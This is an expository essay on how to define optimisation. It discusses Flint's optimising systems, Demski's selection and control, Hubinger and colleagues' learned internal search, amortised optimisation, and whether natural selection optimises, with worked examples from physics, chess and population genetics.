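Another difficulty is that, for continuous quantities, the size of the target relative to the basin depends on how we measure it. Suppose a ball can start anywhere within 10 metres of the bottom of a straight trench and ends up within 1 metre of it. The target is a tenth of the basin if we measure by distance, but a hundredth if we measure by the square of the distance. Distance is the more natural choice here, but there may be no natural choice for the states of a brain or an economy.

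Some goals have no target set. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible will always prefer to go faster, and Flint admits that a bank balance has no upper limit either. A reader proposed keeping the perturbations but replacing the target set with an objective, so that an optimising system would be one that keeps moving up a ranking despite perturbations. This looks like a good amendment, and it brings the definition closer to Yudkowsky's optimisation power, which also starts from a ranking.

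### Hot metal and running water

Another reader asked about a metal bar that is hot at one end. The heat spreads until the temperature is the same everywhere, and if we rewarm one end, the temperature evens out again. Water running downhill looks similar, but people don't usually mean either process when they talk about optimisation.

Whether the bar qualifies depends on what we count. If we divide it into ten segments, each at one of 100 temperatures, only 100 of the $10^{20}$ possible temperature patterns are uniform, so the target is tiny. If we instead count arrangements of molecules, the great majority of those with the same total energy correspond to a nearly uniform temperature, so the target is almost the whole basin.

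Flint uses the second kind of count for the universe. The universe tends towards maximum disorder, but nearly all its possible states are already close to that, so he concludes that it is at most an extremely weak optimising system. (The reader from the physics laboratory drew the opposite conclusion, that a system which gets nearly everything into its target is a strong optimiser.) But the same count would exclude his ball in the valley. By the time the ball stops, its energy has heated the ground and the air, and there are more ways to arrange the molecules of slightly warmer ground than of cooler ground with a ball above it. It seems more consistent to treat the ball, the bar and the running water all as weak optimising systems.

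### Closed systems and disorder

The definition has a deeper problem with entropy, the physicist's measure of disorder. A reader argued that no closed physical system can satisfy the definition, because entropy doesn't decrease in such a system. A seed with soil and sunlight has far fewer possible arrangements than a full-grown tree with the heat it has given off, so the target set is larger than the basin. The same is true without incoming sunlight, as when a mushroom grows from spores in a sealed box.

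Flint calls the tree's target small because he compares the states that contain a full-grown tree with all arrangements of the same atoms, most of which are a thin gas. But his definition requires comparing the target with the basin, which contains only states with a living seed or tree.

We can avoid this problem by requiring convergence only in part of the system, as Flint does in his opening statement, which refers to "some part of the universe". Two balls that start on opposite slopes both end up at the bottom of the valley, so their positions converge. But they disturb the ground and the air in slightly different ways, and if we tracked every molecule, we could still tell the two cases apart. *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025) separates the agent, the part it optimises and the rest of the environment, and identifies three ways to lower the entropy of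 the optimised part without lowering the total. In the first, the agent releases waste heat into the environment.

This repair works, but we have to choose which part of the system should converge, and Flint had hoped to avoid dividing up the system. The choice is still easier than finding the optimiser, because we can decide to watch the ball's position without knowing what moves it.

Another objection is that no system lasts forever. The builders' food and power will run out, and the contents of the chamber will eventually decay into a mixture of gases. Flint suggests that we either assume an outside source of power or ask only whether the system reaches its target by some time $T$. He doesn't think the objection is serious, since we can say that a thermostat controls a house's temperature without adding that both will one day fall apart.

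### Answers in one step and goals already met

One reader objected mainly that the definition requires a process that unfolds over time. Some programs find the best answer without starting from a guess and improving it. To minimise $(x-3)^2$, a program can work out that the slope is $2(x-3)$, set this to zero and solve to get $x = 3$. It is odd to say that this program does not optimise if gradient descent on the same function does.

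Another reader answered that the computer still passes through a series of physical states, so its state when the program starts can serve as the starting point. This is true, but the program still doesn't satisfy the clause about perturbations. If somebody changes the 3 to a 5 halfway through the algebra, the program will return 5. By Flint's definition, the one-step solver is barely an optimising system, even though it gives an exact answer. Flint called the case fascinating and wanted to write about it separately. The example suggests that resisting interference and finding the best option are different abilities, and that the word "optimisation" covers both.

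Requiring the target to be smaller than the basin also seems to exclude systems that only keep things as they are. A reader imagined a highly capable AI that guards the positions of some chess pieces but stops once anyone moves one. Every state in its basin already has the pieces in the right places, so the target and the basin are the same, as with the bottle cap.

Most systems that maintain something don't have this problem. A thermostat brings the temperature back after somebody opens a window, so its basin includes rooms that are too cold. The guard is a harder case, but it qualifies if we define the target as "the pieces are in place and nobody is about to touch them". A state in which a child is reaching for the board is then in the basin but outside the target, and the guard moves the system into the target by distracting the child. The cap can't do anything comparable. But we had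 to look at what the guard does before we could choose this target.

### Later work

Krakovna and Kumar took up the definition in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021). Like Orseau and Ring's toy world, the Game of Life is a cellular automaton. Its cells are alive or dead and all update at once. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Krakovna and Kumar wanted to propose definitions for ideas about embedded agents and test them on small examples. The game suits this because it is deterministic and its states are clearly defined.

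A simple example is a square of four live cells, which never changes if left alone. It is robust to the loss of any one cell, because the killed cell has three live neighbours and comes back at the next step. But it is not robust to the addition of a live cell directly beside it, which makes the whole pattern die out in four steps.

The square's four cells can be alive or dead in 16 ways. If the rest of the grid is empty, five of these lead to the full square and the other 11 lead to an empty grid. The empty grid therefore has the larger basin and qualifies as a target set at least as well as the square does. Krakovna and Kumar's own examples also included death and disorder as targets. A reader objected that a pattern can be dead or disordered in too many ways for these targets to be small compared with their basins.

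The title of Wentworth's *Optimization at a Distance* (2022) suggests another condition, that an optimiser should affect things far from it. This would exclude the bottle cap, which acts only on the water and air that touch it. But affecting distant things isn't enough to make something an optimiser, since the Moon raises tides on Earth without optimising anything.

Researchers had not settled on a definition by early 2026. *Defining optimization*, a page by Altair's research group Dovetail, says there is no accepted formal definition and treats finding one as a core research problem. The group also wants practical methods for telling whether a system is optimising, how strongly and towards what, since a correct definition might be too hard to apply directly.

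One difficult case on Dovetail's list is the ergodic system, which eventually passes through all the states available to it and so can't stay in a small target set forever. Many physical systems may be ergodic in the very long run, so Dovetail suggests that optimisation can be a temporary property of the path a system takes, which fits Flint's time limit. The group is inclined to accept that simple systems with attractors are optimisers, though boring ones, and to look for the more interesting kind among agents.

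## Selection, control and search inside a model

By Flint's definition, a thermostat is an optimising system even though it never compares two ways of heating a room, and a program that solves an equation in one step hardly is one, even though it finds the best answer. Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, argues that the word "optimiser" covers two quite different kinds of process, which he calls selection and control, and that people make mistakes when they don't distinguish them.

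### Comparing candidates and steering events

Selection compares explicitly given candidates and keeps the best. For example, a program that looks for good neural network settings tries one combination, measures how well the network performs, and then tries another. It can test any combination and gets direct feedback on each. Testing a bad combination doesn't make the next one any worse. It just wastes time, because only the combination that the program finally returns matters.

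Control steers a single course of events and cannot take moves back. Demski's main example is a heat-seeking missile, which has sensors to locate its target and moving parts to change its course. The missile flies only one path. If it turns too early, it can't go back and turn later, and the turn limits where it can go next. The sensors provide some feedback during the flight, but the full result comes only at the end, when it is too late to use.

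Optimisation power is easier to apply to selection than to control, because the candidates and the objective are given and we can compare the program's answer with a randomly chosen candidate. The missile's other possible flights never happen, so we have to decide what they would have been and which ones to count. If the missile doesn't contain an objective, we also have to infer one from its behaviour. Demski calls this "very subjective". Choosing a default for the courier raises the same difficulty.

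### The best of many draws

We can calculate how much selection gains in a simple case. Suppose a program draws 1,023 candidates at random and keeps the best. If it drew one more, each of the 1,024 would be equally likely to be the best of them all, so the new one would beat the old winner with probability 1 in 1,024. On average, then, only 1 candidate in 1,024 is better than the winner, which corresponds to 10 bits of optimisation power. (If we average the scores instead of the fractions, we get about 10.8 bits.)

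Each further bit requires twice as many draws, so 20 bits takes about a million. Demski uses "filter" for a process that accepts or rejects candidates in a single pass, and thinks its power is limited because it has only one round. A process that builds on its earlier results can do far better. For example, it could start with twenty coins, ten of them showing heads, and on each try turn over one at random, turning it back if there are now fewer heads. This takes about 59 tries on average to reach twenty heads, whereas throwing all the coins afresh each time takes about a million.

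The gain depends on the objective. It is so large here because every extra head raises the score, so the process can keep partial successes. If twenty heads scored one point and everything else scored nothing, earlier tries would give no hint about which coins to turn.

### Looking for the boundary

Demski considers several ways to make his distinction between selection and control precise, and finds an exception to each. One is by how hard it is to test candidates. The harder testing is, the more a search has to rely on choosing well without it. If testing is impossible, the search has to produce a single untested candidate, which looks like pure control. But a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller, and a chess program that compares moves is still doing selection, even though it usually can't calculate exactly how good each move is.

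Demski argues that a controller's choices need not affect its later options. The example is a gambler who faces several slot machines with different, unknown odds. Playing one machine doesn't change the odds on any of them, but the gambler wins or loses real money each time, and so has to balance trying unfamiliar machines against playing the one that has paid best so far. Demski counts this as control because every choice matters for its own sake.

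This suggests distinguishing selection from control by asking whether only the final result matters or every step does. Demski thinks this is the best definition he considers, but it doesn't fully satisfy him because he counts natural selection as selection even though it has no final output. He suggests that selection and control may be two ways to analyse a system. We treat a chess program as a controller when we ask how many games it wins, and as a selector when we ask how it picks the best move from those it considers.

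A reader who works with control systems objected to the idea that we resort to control when testing would take too many resources. The reader's example was heating a hot tub from 60 to 102 degrees Fahrenheit. Leaving the heater on until the water is warm enough works at least as well as any other schedule, so we don't need to try others. The reader argued that we search only when we don't know such a rule. Demski replied that search also requires a good understanding of the situation, and works best in games like chess, where we know the rules perfectly.

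Knowing the rules of chess lets us work out what position a move leads to, but it doesn't give us a formula for the best move. Search is useful when we can evaluate candidates and have no quicker way to find the best one.

### Rocks and spreadsheets

Wentworth thinks it is usually more helpful to ask whether a process works on things in the world or on things in a model. He imagines a pile of rocks from which we want the heaviest one that doesn't outweigh a reference weight. We can compare each rock to the reference weight on a balance scale and throw the rock away if it is heavier. Otherwise, we compare it to the best rock so far and keep the heavier of the two. Wentworth calls this search in the territory.

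We could instead weigh each rock, enter the weights in a spreadsheet and compare the numbers. Wentworth calls this search in the map. The algorithm is the same, but we then have to find the rock in the pile that matches the winning entry.

The balance method succeeds as long as the balance works. For the spreadsheet method to succeed, the scale must stay calibrated and give precise enough readings, the data must not get corrupted, and we have to know which rock each entry describes. If the scale rounds to the nearest gram, for example, the spreadsheet may list the same weight for two rocks that a good balance would tell apart.

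The advantage of a map is that we can make it before we know what we will use it for. The same spreadsheet will help us find the lightest rock, or several rocks that together weigh ten kilograms. Wentworth compares it to a street map, which takes a lot of work to make but can help many people find many different routes.

Some of this saving is possible without a map, if we can arrange the world conveniently. If we have 100 unsorted rocks and only a balance, each search with a new reference weight takes up to 199 comparisons. Sorting the rocks by weight takes at most 573 comparisons with a standard method, and each search then takes at most seven. In these worst cases, sorting first takes fewer comparisons in total by the third search. However, a spreadsheet is usually easier to rearrange than a heap of rocks.

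We still have to guess which information to record. As one reader pointed out, a list of the rocks' weights is no use if somebody later asks for the most beautiful rock.

Another reader doubted that the distinction was real, since a map is also a physical thing and the two methods differ only in where they store information. The spreadsheet is indeed as much a part of the world as the rocks, but working on a map lets us consider things without making them happen. For example, a courier can compare three routes without driving any of them.

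Wentworth's distinction also doesn't exactly match Demski's. Searching the pile with a balance has all the features of selection, because we can test any rock and only the one we finally keep matters. Yet it takes place in the territory, as the missile's flight does. Wentworth prefers his own distinction because he thinks alternatives that never happen exist only in a model. This matters more for the courier, who will make only one of the three journeys, than for the rocks, which are all in the pile.

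### Optimisers that search internally

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define optimisers by selection: a system is an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or the like for those that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". They wanted to discuss learned optimisers, which are trained systems that do such a search themselves. Speaking to Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger described the definition as "very mechanistic".

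By this definition, whether something is an optimiser depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its effects, which is the kind of criterion Filan wanted. The bottle cap doesn't qualify because it runs no algorithm. Hubinger and his co-authors don't infer objectives from behaviour alone, because even a bottle cap can be described as perfectly pursuing the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

A co-author later gave another reason for focusing on search. In a very unfamiliar situation, a system that searches should still pick something that scores well on its objective, whereas a controller that doesn't search may stop working. The co-author had little confidence in this argument and would have preferred a definition based purely on behaviour, because the damage comes from behaviour, but the group hadn't found one. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that search may be neither necessary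 nor sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

### Three test cases

An ordinary thermostat is not an optimiser by this definition, because it does not compare options. It may store a target of 20 degrees, but all it does is switch the heater on when the room is colder than that.

We could build another thermostat that does search. Suppose the room is at 18 degrees. The new device predicts that after ten minutes the room will be at 19 degrees with the heater on and 17.5 with it off. It calculates that these are 1 and 2.5 degrees from the target, and switches the heater on. This device is a very simple optimiser by Hubinger's definition, but we might never notice the difference from the outside.

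A lookup table lists an answer for each input. A delivery firm with 50 depots could use a route planner to find the best route from each depot to every other, and print all 2,450 answers. The planner has already done the search, so a courier only has to find the right line in the table. The table isn't an optimiser, even though its answers match the planner's until a road closes and the planner finds a different route.

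The hardest case is Gauss-Jordan elimination, a method for solving several linear equations at once. Suppose we want to minimise

$$x^2 + xy + y^2 - 7x - 8y.$$

At the lowest point, the slope is zero in both directions, which gives

$$2x + y = 7, \qquad x + 2y = 8.$$

Subtracting half of the first equation from the second eliminates $x$ and leaves $1.5y = 4.5$, so $y = 3$ and $x = 2$. We have found the best possible answer without trying any pair of values or calculating the objective anywhere, even at the answer.

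In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, Vendrov (2022) thinks it would be strange to call this method a search. He defines a search as a process that evaluates several candidates and returns the best, and says it is more search-like when it considers more candidates. Wentworth replied with a broader definition, in which a search takes any problem from a wide class and returns a solution that scores well. Vendrov pointed out that this would include Gauss-Jordan elimination. When another reader said it would also include lookup tables, Wentworth answered that it excludes methods that only work for a small number of problems.

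Wentworth argued for the broader definition on the grounds that good search methods list relatively few options. People working on a hard problem mostly break it into parts and look for analogies. Vendrov agreed that people might directly evaluate only a few dozen possibilities, but concluded that human problem-solving is not very search-like.

Vendrov's use of "search" is closer to the everyday one, and it makes clear why elimination isn't a search. But it has the odd consequence that a chess program becomes less search-like if it learns to ignore half of the bad moves and plays just as well. Vendrov accepts that a perfectly efficient search would never consider an inferior option and would be the same as ideal control. So the number of candidates a system considers may indicate how it reaches its answers, but it doesn't measure how well the system optimises.

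Demski later described the range between these cases in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*. The range starts with brute-force search, which tries a huge number of possibilities, followed by searches with shortcuts. Methods such as binary search come next. They still repeat steps, but only a few, because they use the structure of the problem. Calculus finds answers without repeated steps. Decision trees do a little computation, and lookup tables, at the other end of the range, do almost none.

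He doesn't think AI safety requires us to draw a line anywhere on this scale. If two systems pursue a harmful objective equally well, it doesn't matter which of them searches. That seems right about the harm, but someone who wants to find or change the objective by inspecting a system still needs to know whether the system stores one.

It is also unclear whether people qualify as optimisers under Hubinger's definition. Hubinger and his colleagues assume that human brains run goal-directed optimisation algorithms. A critic doubted this, because presumably no part of the brain explicitly encodes an objective that we then try to maximise. A courier seems to qualify while comparing routes by travel time, even if nothing in the courier's brain ranks whole lives this way.

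### Working it out now or using earlier answers

The delivery firm's table relies on a search that somebody else did earlier. Machine learning researchers make a related distinction between direct and amortised optimisation. Direct optimisation works out the best or nearly best answer when the problem comes up, while amortised optimisation applies a function learned from earlier answers. The term comes from accounting, where amortising a cost means spreading it over time.

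Suppose the route planner takes two seconds to find each route. Filling in the table takes about 82 minutes, which is wasteful if couriers ask for ten routes, but worthwhile if they ask for a hundred thousand. Unlike a table, a learned function can also estimate answers to questions that weren't among its examples.

*Clarifying mesa-optimization* illustrates this with a chess grandmaster who has one second to choose a move. A second is probably too short for a careful search, so the grandmaster relies on rules of thumb. But the grandmaster learned these rules over years of play, much of it spent searching through possible moves with more time. On this account, the quick decisions resemble the results of optimisation, even though the grandmaster isn't optimising when making them.

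A direct chess program can play extremely well given only the rules and enough computing time, whereas an amortised one has to learn from millions of games but can then choose a move almost immediately. With more computing power, direct optimisation gets closer to the best answer by its objective, while amortised optimisation gets closer to the pattern in its examples, including any mistakes. The two may also behave differently in new situations, because a direct optimiser can arrive at a plan unlike anything it has done before, but an amortised optimiser depends on what it has learned.

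Many systems combine them. Vendrov mentioned AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It considers tens of thousands of positions before choosing a move. It also contains a network that learned to imitate the results of these searches and can choose a move by itself. Vendrov expected that the network alone does no searching, but he wasn't sure.

### Searches inside controllers, and controllers inside searches

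Demski also uses chess programs to show how selection and control can be combined. In a real game, the program can't take back a move, and each move affects which ones will be possible later, so it is a controller. But before each move, it searches through possible continuations in its model of the game, where it can take back any move. Demski thinks putting a search inside a controller this way is the best method we know for building very powerful controllers.

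We can then judge the system as a selector, by how highly the options it finds score in its world model, or as a controller, by how well it achieves its goals in the world. A route planner that doesn't know a bridge is closed may find the quickest route on its map and still make the courier late, because search can't make up for what the model leaves out.

One reader proposed that anything that searches internally is also an optimising system in Flint's sense. Another replied that a system with a false world model may search for good plans without optimising anything in its environment. The first reader answered that the program's own variables would still settle on a small set of values. Although that doesn't help the courier, it may satisfy Flint's definition if we draw the boundary around the computer.

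Control can also happen inside a search. Each test of a candidate takes time that the search can't get back, so choosing what to test next is a control problem, even if the search can return to any candidate later. Flint's square-root program is a simple example. It repeatedly corrects its guess, much as a thermostat corrects the temperature of a room, and these corrections together make up the search.

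When tests are very slow, planning them can be worthwhile. If each test means training a large neural network for a week, a program could build a model of how good the untested settings are likely to be, then search that model for the most informative series of tests. This puts a search inside the controller that guides the original search. Such methods exist, but Demski says that planning the tests usually takes more time than it saves.

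In the discussion under *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski said he used to define an agent as "both a searcher and a controller", meaning something that uses an internal search to carry out a task in the outside world. A chess program fits this definition, but an ordinary thermostat doesn't, because it never searches. A program that only picks the best entry in a spreadsheet doesn't fit either, because it controls nothing outside itself. Demski worried that the definition might be too restrictive.

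Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whose objection had started the discussion, liked the definition and used it to compare people with evolution. He wrote that humans "control using a process of iterative search", while evolution "searches using a process of iterative control". A person usually controls events through a series of fairly simple actions, and may search for the best one each time. When people try to wipe out a virus and it keeps mutating, evolution is in a sense steering towards a world where the virus survives. Over a much longer time, many small steps like these can produce a very complex organism.

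## Whether evolution is an optimiser

Evolution by natural selection is usually called an optimiser because it has produced eyes, wings and brains without a designer. The members of a population vary, their offspring tend to inherit the differences, and some types leave more offspring than others. A type's fitness is the expected number of offspring of one of its members, and natural selection is the change in how common each type is due to differences in fitness.

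### A fitter type takes over

Suppose a large population of bacteria contains two types. A member of the first leaves 1.1 offspring on average and a member of the second leaves 1.0. If the first type starts at 1 per cent of the population, the ratio of the first type to the second after $n$ generations is

$$\frac{1}{99} \times 1.1^n.$$

The fitter type makes up half the population after about 48 generations and 99 per cent after about 96. An accident that kills nine in ten of its members along the way delays the takeover by only about 24 generations.

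*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) gives the general result that, if fitnesses are fixed and there is no mutation, mean fitness rises until only the fittest of the original types are left. This looks like optimisation, with the types as candidates and fitness as the objective. But selection by itself can't produce a type that was missing at the start, and the result depends on fitnesses staying fixed.

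### The Price equation

To see what happens more generally, we need a way to separate the effect of selection from everything else. The geneticist George Price found an equation for the change in the average of any trait. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes it in a form equivalent to

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \text{Cov}(w, z) + \text{E}(w\, \Delta z).$$

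Here $z$ is the trait, $\bar{z}$ is its average, and $w$ is an individual's relative fitness, which is its fitness divided by the population's mean fitness. The first term is the covariance between relative fitness and the trait, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. The second term is the average difference in the trait between offspring and their parents, weighted by each parent's number of offspring.

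Suppose half the plants in a field are 10 cm tall and leave one seedling each, while the other half are 20 cm tall and leave three. The average height is 15 cm. Mean fitness is 2, so the relative fitnesses are 0.5 and 1.5, and their covariance with height is 2.5 cm. If seedlings grow exactly as tall as their parents, the second term is zero and the next generation averages 17.5 cm. But if the soil has become poorer and every seedling ends up 4 cm shorter than its parent, the second term is −4 cm and the average falls to 13.5 cm, even though selection still favoured tall plants.

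The Price equation is true of every population because it only rearranges the definition of a change in an average. Frank calls it a notational description of change. It therefore can't show that evolution optimises anything, though it helps us see what such a claim would require.

### What Fisher's theorem covers

If the trait is fitness itself, the first term is the covariance of fitness with itself, which is its variance. A variance is never negative, so selection seems always to increase mean fitness. The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published a result of this kind in 1930, his "fundamental theorem of natural selection". According to the theorem, the rate of increase in fitness equals the genetic variance in fitness. Fisher compared it to the second law of thermodynamics.

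Most readers took the theorem to mean that a population's mean fitness never falls, and then found cases where it does. In the simplest case, the whole population is of the best type, so any mutation to another type lowers the mean. *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* mentions another cause, recombination, which is the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction. Suppose organisms with the gene pairs AB or ab have fitness 1, and those with the mixed pairs Ab or aB have fitness 0.5. If half the population is AB and half is ab, mean fitness is 1. After one generation of random mating with free reshuffling, a quarter of the offspring have a mixed pair, and mean fitness falls to 0.875.

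In *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, Price (1972) argued that the theorem was correct but that readers had misunderstood it. Fisher was describing only the part of the change in mean fitness that he attributed to natural selection. To calculate this part, we let gene frequencies change but hold each gene's average effect on fitness fixed. Fisher counted everything else as a change in the environment, including the weather, other species, crowding and the way genes affect one another. The variance in the theorem is also only the additive part, which comes from adding up the average effects of single genes.

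In *On the interpretation and relevance of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, Ewens and Lessard (2015) state that, for separate generations, the partial change in mean fitness is exactly the additive genetic variance in fitness divided by mean fitness. For the bacteria, when the two types are equally common, this is 0.0025 divided by 1.05, or about 0.0024. Here the partial change is also the total change, because the fitnesses are fixed.

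Price wrote that selection generally improves a species' fitness to live "under the conditions that existed an instant earlier". The conditions then change, partly because selection has changed the population. He concluded that total mean fitness was about as likely to fall as to rise under natural selection. He thought Fisher had found the total uninteresting because a species can't keep growing or shrinking over long periods without overrunning the earth or dying out.

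The theorem is true on this reading, but it no longer supports the idea that evolution climbs towards a maximum. Frank (2011) says in *Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* that Fisher never meant the theorem to describe the long-term course of evolution. Ewens and Lessard are unhappy even with calling the partial change the part due to natural selection, and they take a negative view of the theorem's long-term relevance.

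### Frequency-dependent selection

The fitness of a type often depends on how common each type is, and selection is then called frequency-dependent. The prisoner's dilemma, a standard game about cooperation, gives an example we can work out in full. Individuals meet in random pairs, and each cooperates or defects. Two cooperators leave 3 offspring each, and two defectors leave 1 each. If a defector meets a cooperator, the defector leaves 5 and the cooperator none. Offspring behave like their parents.

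If a fraction $x$ of the population cooperates, then

$$\text{cooperators' fitness} = 3x, \qquad \text{defectors' fitness} = 1 + 4x.$$

Defectors are always fitter than cooperators, by $1 + x$, so they spread. Mean fitness is $1 + 3x - x^2$, which falls steadily as cooperators disappear. In a population of cooperators with one rare defector, it falls from almost 3 to almost 1.

A numerical example shows Price's division of the change. Suppose half the population cooperates. Cooperators leave 1.5 offspring and defectors leave 3, so the mean is 2.25. In the next generation, only a third cooperate. If each type had kept its old fitness, the mean would now be 2.5, and this increase of 0.25 is the one Fisher's theorem gives. But everyone now meets fewer cooperators, so cooperators leave only 1 offspring and defectors leave 2.33, and the mean falls to 1.89. *The purpose of adaptation* uses selfish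 behaviour to illustrate the same point, that selection directly raises average fitness but the social environment deteriorates by more than enough to cancel the gain.

In this example, the proportion of defectors still rises. Among side-blotched lizards, no type's proportion keeps rising, because three types of male with different throat colours spread in turn, a cycle Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively described in 1996. Orange males are aggressive and take over large territories, including those of blue males. Yellow males look like females and sneak into the orange males' territories to mate. Blue males guard their mates closely, which works against the yellow males. So orange spreads when blue is common, yellow spreads when orange is common, and blue spreads when yellow is common.

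No fixed ranking of the three colours can explain this, because it would have to put orange above blue, yellow above orange and blue above yellow, which is circular. A score for the whole population can't rise at every step either, because the population eventually returns to roughly its starting mix and would have to get its old score back. *Natural Selection beyond Life?*, a workshop report, makes the general point that in systems like rock-paper-scissors we can't define a fitness function whose maximum is where the population settles.

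A similar problem arises when species evolve together. The colour vision of bees and the colours of the flowers they visit suit each other. Brette, in *What is computational neuroscience?*, uses this example to argue that evolution has no criterion that exists before the process starts. He also objects to saying that the brain evolved for language, since there was no language before there were speakers. Brette accepts that survival and reproduction may have been the criterion throughout, but thinks this explains little. The same criterion applies to humans and to nematode worms, so it can't explain why humans talk and worms don't.

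His argument is stronger against explanations of particular organs than against calling evolution an optimiser, because the same criterion can lead to different results from different starting points. Flint's square-root program, for example, can reach either root. The lizards are a more serious problem for the claim that evolution is an optimiser.

### Do organisms maximise their fitness?

Many biologists who study behaviour assume that animals act as if they were trying to maximise their fitness. This assumption can be right even when mean fitness falls. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is each individual's best strategy at every stage. Selection therefore leads to a population in which each individual does as well as it can given what the others do, but mean fitness is as low as possible.

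The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to give this way of thinking a mathematical basis. His Formal Darwinism project connects equations for gene frequencies with an optimisation problem, in which an individual has a set of possible strategies and fitness is the objective. If all individuals use the best available strategy, selection has no differences to act on and no alternative strategy could spread. Conversely, if both of these conditions hold, all individuals must already be using the best strategy.

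Grafen also gives Fisher's theorem a larger role than Ewens does. *Defining fitness in an uncertain world* reports his view that the theorem matters because it defines fitness and proves that selection always acts to improve it. Other forces may cancel the improvement, and on average over a species' history they probably do. *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* reports an opposing consensus among mathematical population geneticists, who accept the theorem but think that nobody has yet found its biological significance, mainly because it covers only the partial change.

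The philosopher Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, finds that neither the modern reading of Fisher's theorem nor Grafen's connections establish a significant general principle of maximisation. He suggests looking instead for principles that hold under certain conditions, then checking whether those conditions held when a particular trait evolved. This seems right, because a theorem about what would be true if no alternative could spread doesn't show that populations ever reach that state, and the lizard populations don't reach it.

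Brette gives an example of the more limited kind of claim. A squid's escape reflex depends on signals travelling quickly along one very thick nerve fibre. The physiologist Alan Hodgkin therefore assumed that selection had favoured speed in this fibre, and tried to predict how densely its surface should be packed with the channels that carry the signal. His prediction doesn't require squid to be optimal in every respect.

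Another philosopher, Samir Okasha, separates two ideas in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018). Biologists sometimes treat the organism as an agent that pursues survival and reproduction, and sometimes treat natural selection as an agent that chooses among variants. Okasha defends the first idea where an organism's traits work together towards a single goal, which they don't always do. For instance, some genes get into more than half of an animal's sperm while harming the animal. He is more critical of the second idea, partly because selection doesn't reliably increase mean fitness.

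### Peaks that take too long to reach

Even if the fitness of every type is fixed, with no frequency dependence, evolution may fail to find the fittest one. Biologists picture the possible genotypes, or complete sets of genes, as a landscape in which height is fitness and neighbouring genotypes differ by one mutation. A peak is a genotype that is fitter than all its neighbours. If mutations are rare, a population mostly moves uphill one mutation at a time, so it may get stuck on a peak that isn't the highest.

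Suppose genotype ab has fitness 1.0, Ab and aB have 0.9, and AB has 1.2. A population of ab is on a local peak, since either mutation alone lowers fitness. An engineer who knew the numbers would make both changes at once, but selection tends to remove the first mutation before the second occurs. The geneticist Sewall Wright, who introduced the fitness landscape in 1932, thought populations needed chance fluctuations and migration to cross such valleys of lower fitness.

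*Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that measured part of a real landscape. Five mutations together make a bacterial enzyme far more effective against an antibiotic, and they can occur in 120 orders. The researchers built every intermediate version of the gene and found that only 18 of those orders improved resistance at every step.

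More peaks don't always make the best ones harder to reach, though. Srivastava and colleagues discuss a model in which every genotype has a random fitness, so the landscape is as rugged as possible. If genotypes are long and each position has four possible values, as in DNA, about 53 per cent of all genotypes can reach an average peak by uphill steps. Large measured landscapes of two bacterial proteins are also rugged but easy to cross. But a population won't necessarily take a path that exists, since the same starting point may have uphill paths to many peaks.

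Another possible obstacle is that the path to a peak is too long. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, studied a standard model in which each gene's contribution to fitness depends on a few other genes. If it depends on two, some landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path is exponentially long, so that adding a few more genes can double the number of steps. He also proved that if certain search problems have no fast solution, as computer scientists generally believe, then no evolutionary process, even one that needn't go uphill, can quickly reach even a local peak on every landscape in this model.

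In *Computational complexity as an ultimate constraint on evolution* (2019), Kaznatcheev extended the argument to landscapes with a single peak, where a population can't get stuck anywhere else. On some of them, a population that always moves to its fittest neighbour still takes an exponential number of steps. Srivastava and colleagues quote his example with 120 genes, in which reaching the peak would take longer than the time since the Big Bang, even if a new mutation spread through the whole population every second. If the genes acted independently and each had two versions, 120 steps would be enough. A path can be so long because 120 such genes have about $10^{36}$ possible combinations, far more than the roughly $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds since the Big Bang.

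Srivastava and colleagues advise against drawing conclusions about nature from this result. Nobody knows whether such landscapes are common, or even exist, outside mathematics, and the models greatly simplify how evolution works. The result does show that selection won't necessarily reach the top just because it always goes uphill, even when there is only one top and it never moves.

### Selection as Bayesian updating

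The calculation for the bacteria also describes how a person gradually becomes convinced of something. Suppose you give a hypothesis a probability of 1 per cent, and each new piece of evidence is 1.1 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. After about 96 pieces of evidence, Bayes's rule gives the hypothesis a probability of 99 per cent. The terms correspond as follows.

| Natural selection | Bayesian updating |
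|---|---|
| A type's share of the population | A hypothesis's prior probability |
| Relative fitness | How well the hypothesis predicted the evidence, relative to the average |
| The type's share in the next generation | The hypothesis's posterior probability |

The mathematician Marc Harper and the statistician Cosma Shalizi both described this match in 2009. Shalizi studied what happens when all the hypotheses are false. Under suitable conditions, the probability then concentrates on those closest to the truth, much as selection favours the best available types even if none of them is any good.

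Harper also considered frequency-dependent selection. In some games, the population has a stable mix of types that it returns to after a small group with a different mix invades. He showed that the divergence between the stable mix and the current one, a standard measure from information theory, shrinks as the population returns. So mean fitness isn't the only candidate for a quantity that evolution steadily changes in one direction. But calculating this divergence requires knowing the stable mix, and not every game has one.

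The match between selection and Bayes's rule is mathematically exact, but it has limits as support for the idea that evolution learns or optimises. Frank's version defines a type's relative fitness as the ratio of its share in the next generation to its share in this one. Any change in the shares of existing types then counts as an update on evidence, even if a flood that killed at random caused it. The match is more informative if we know the fitnesses independently. It also covers only selection, because Bayes's rule has no counterpart to mutation, so a hypothesis with a probability of zero stays at zero. A defector's fitness also depends on how many others defect, whereas how well a hypothesis predicts the evidence doesn't normally depend on how many people believe it.

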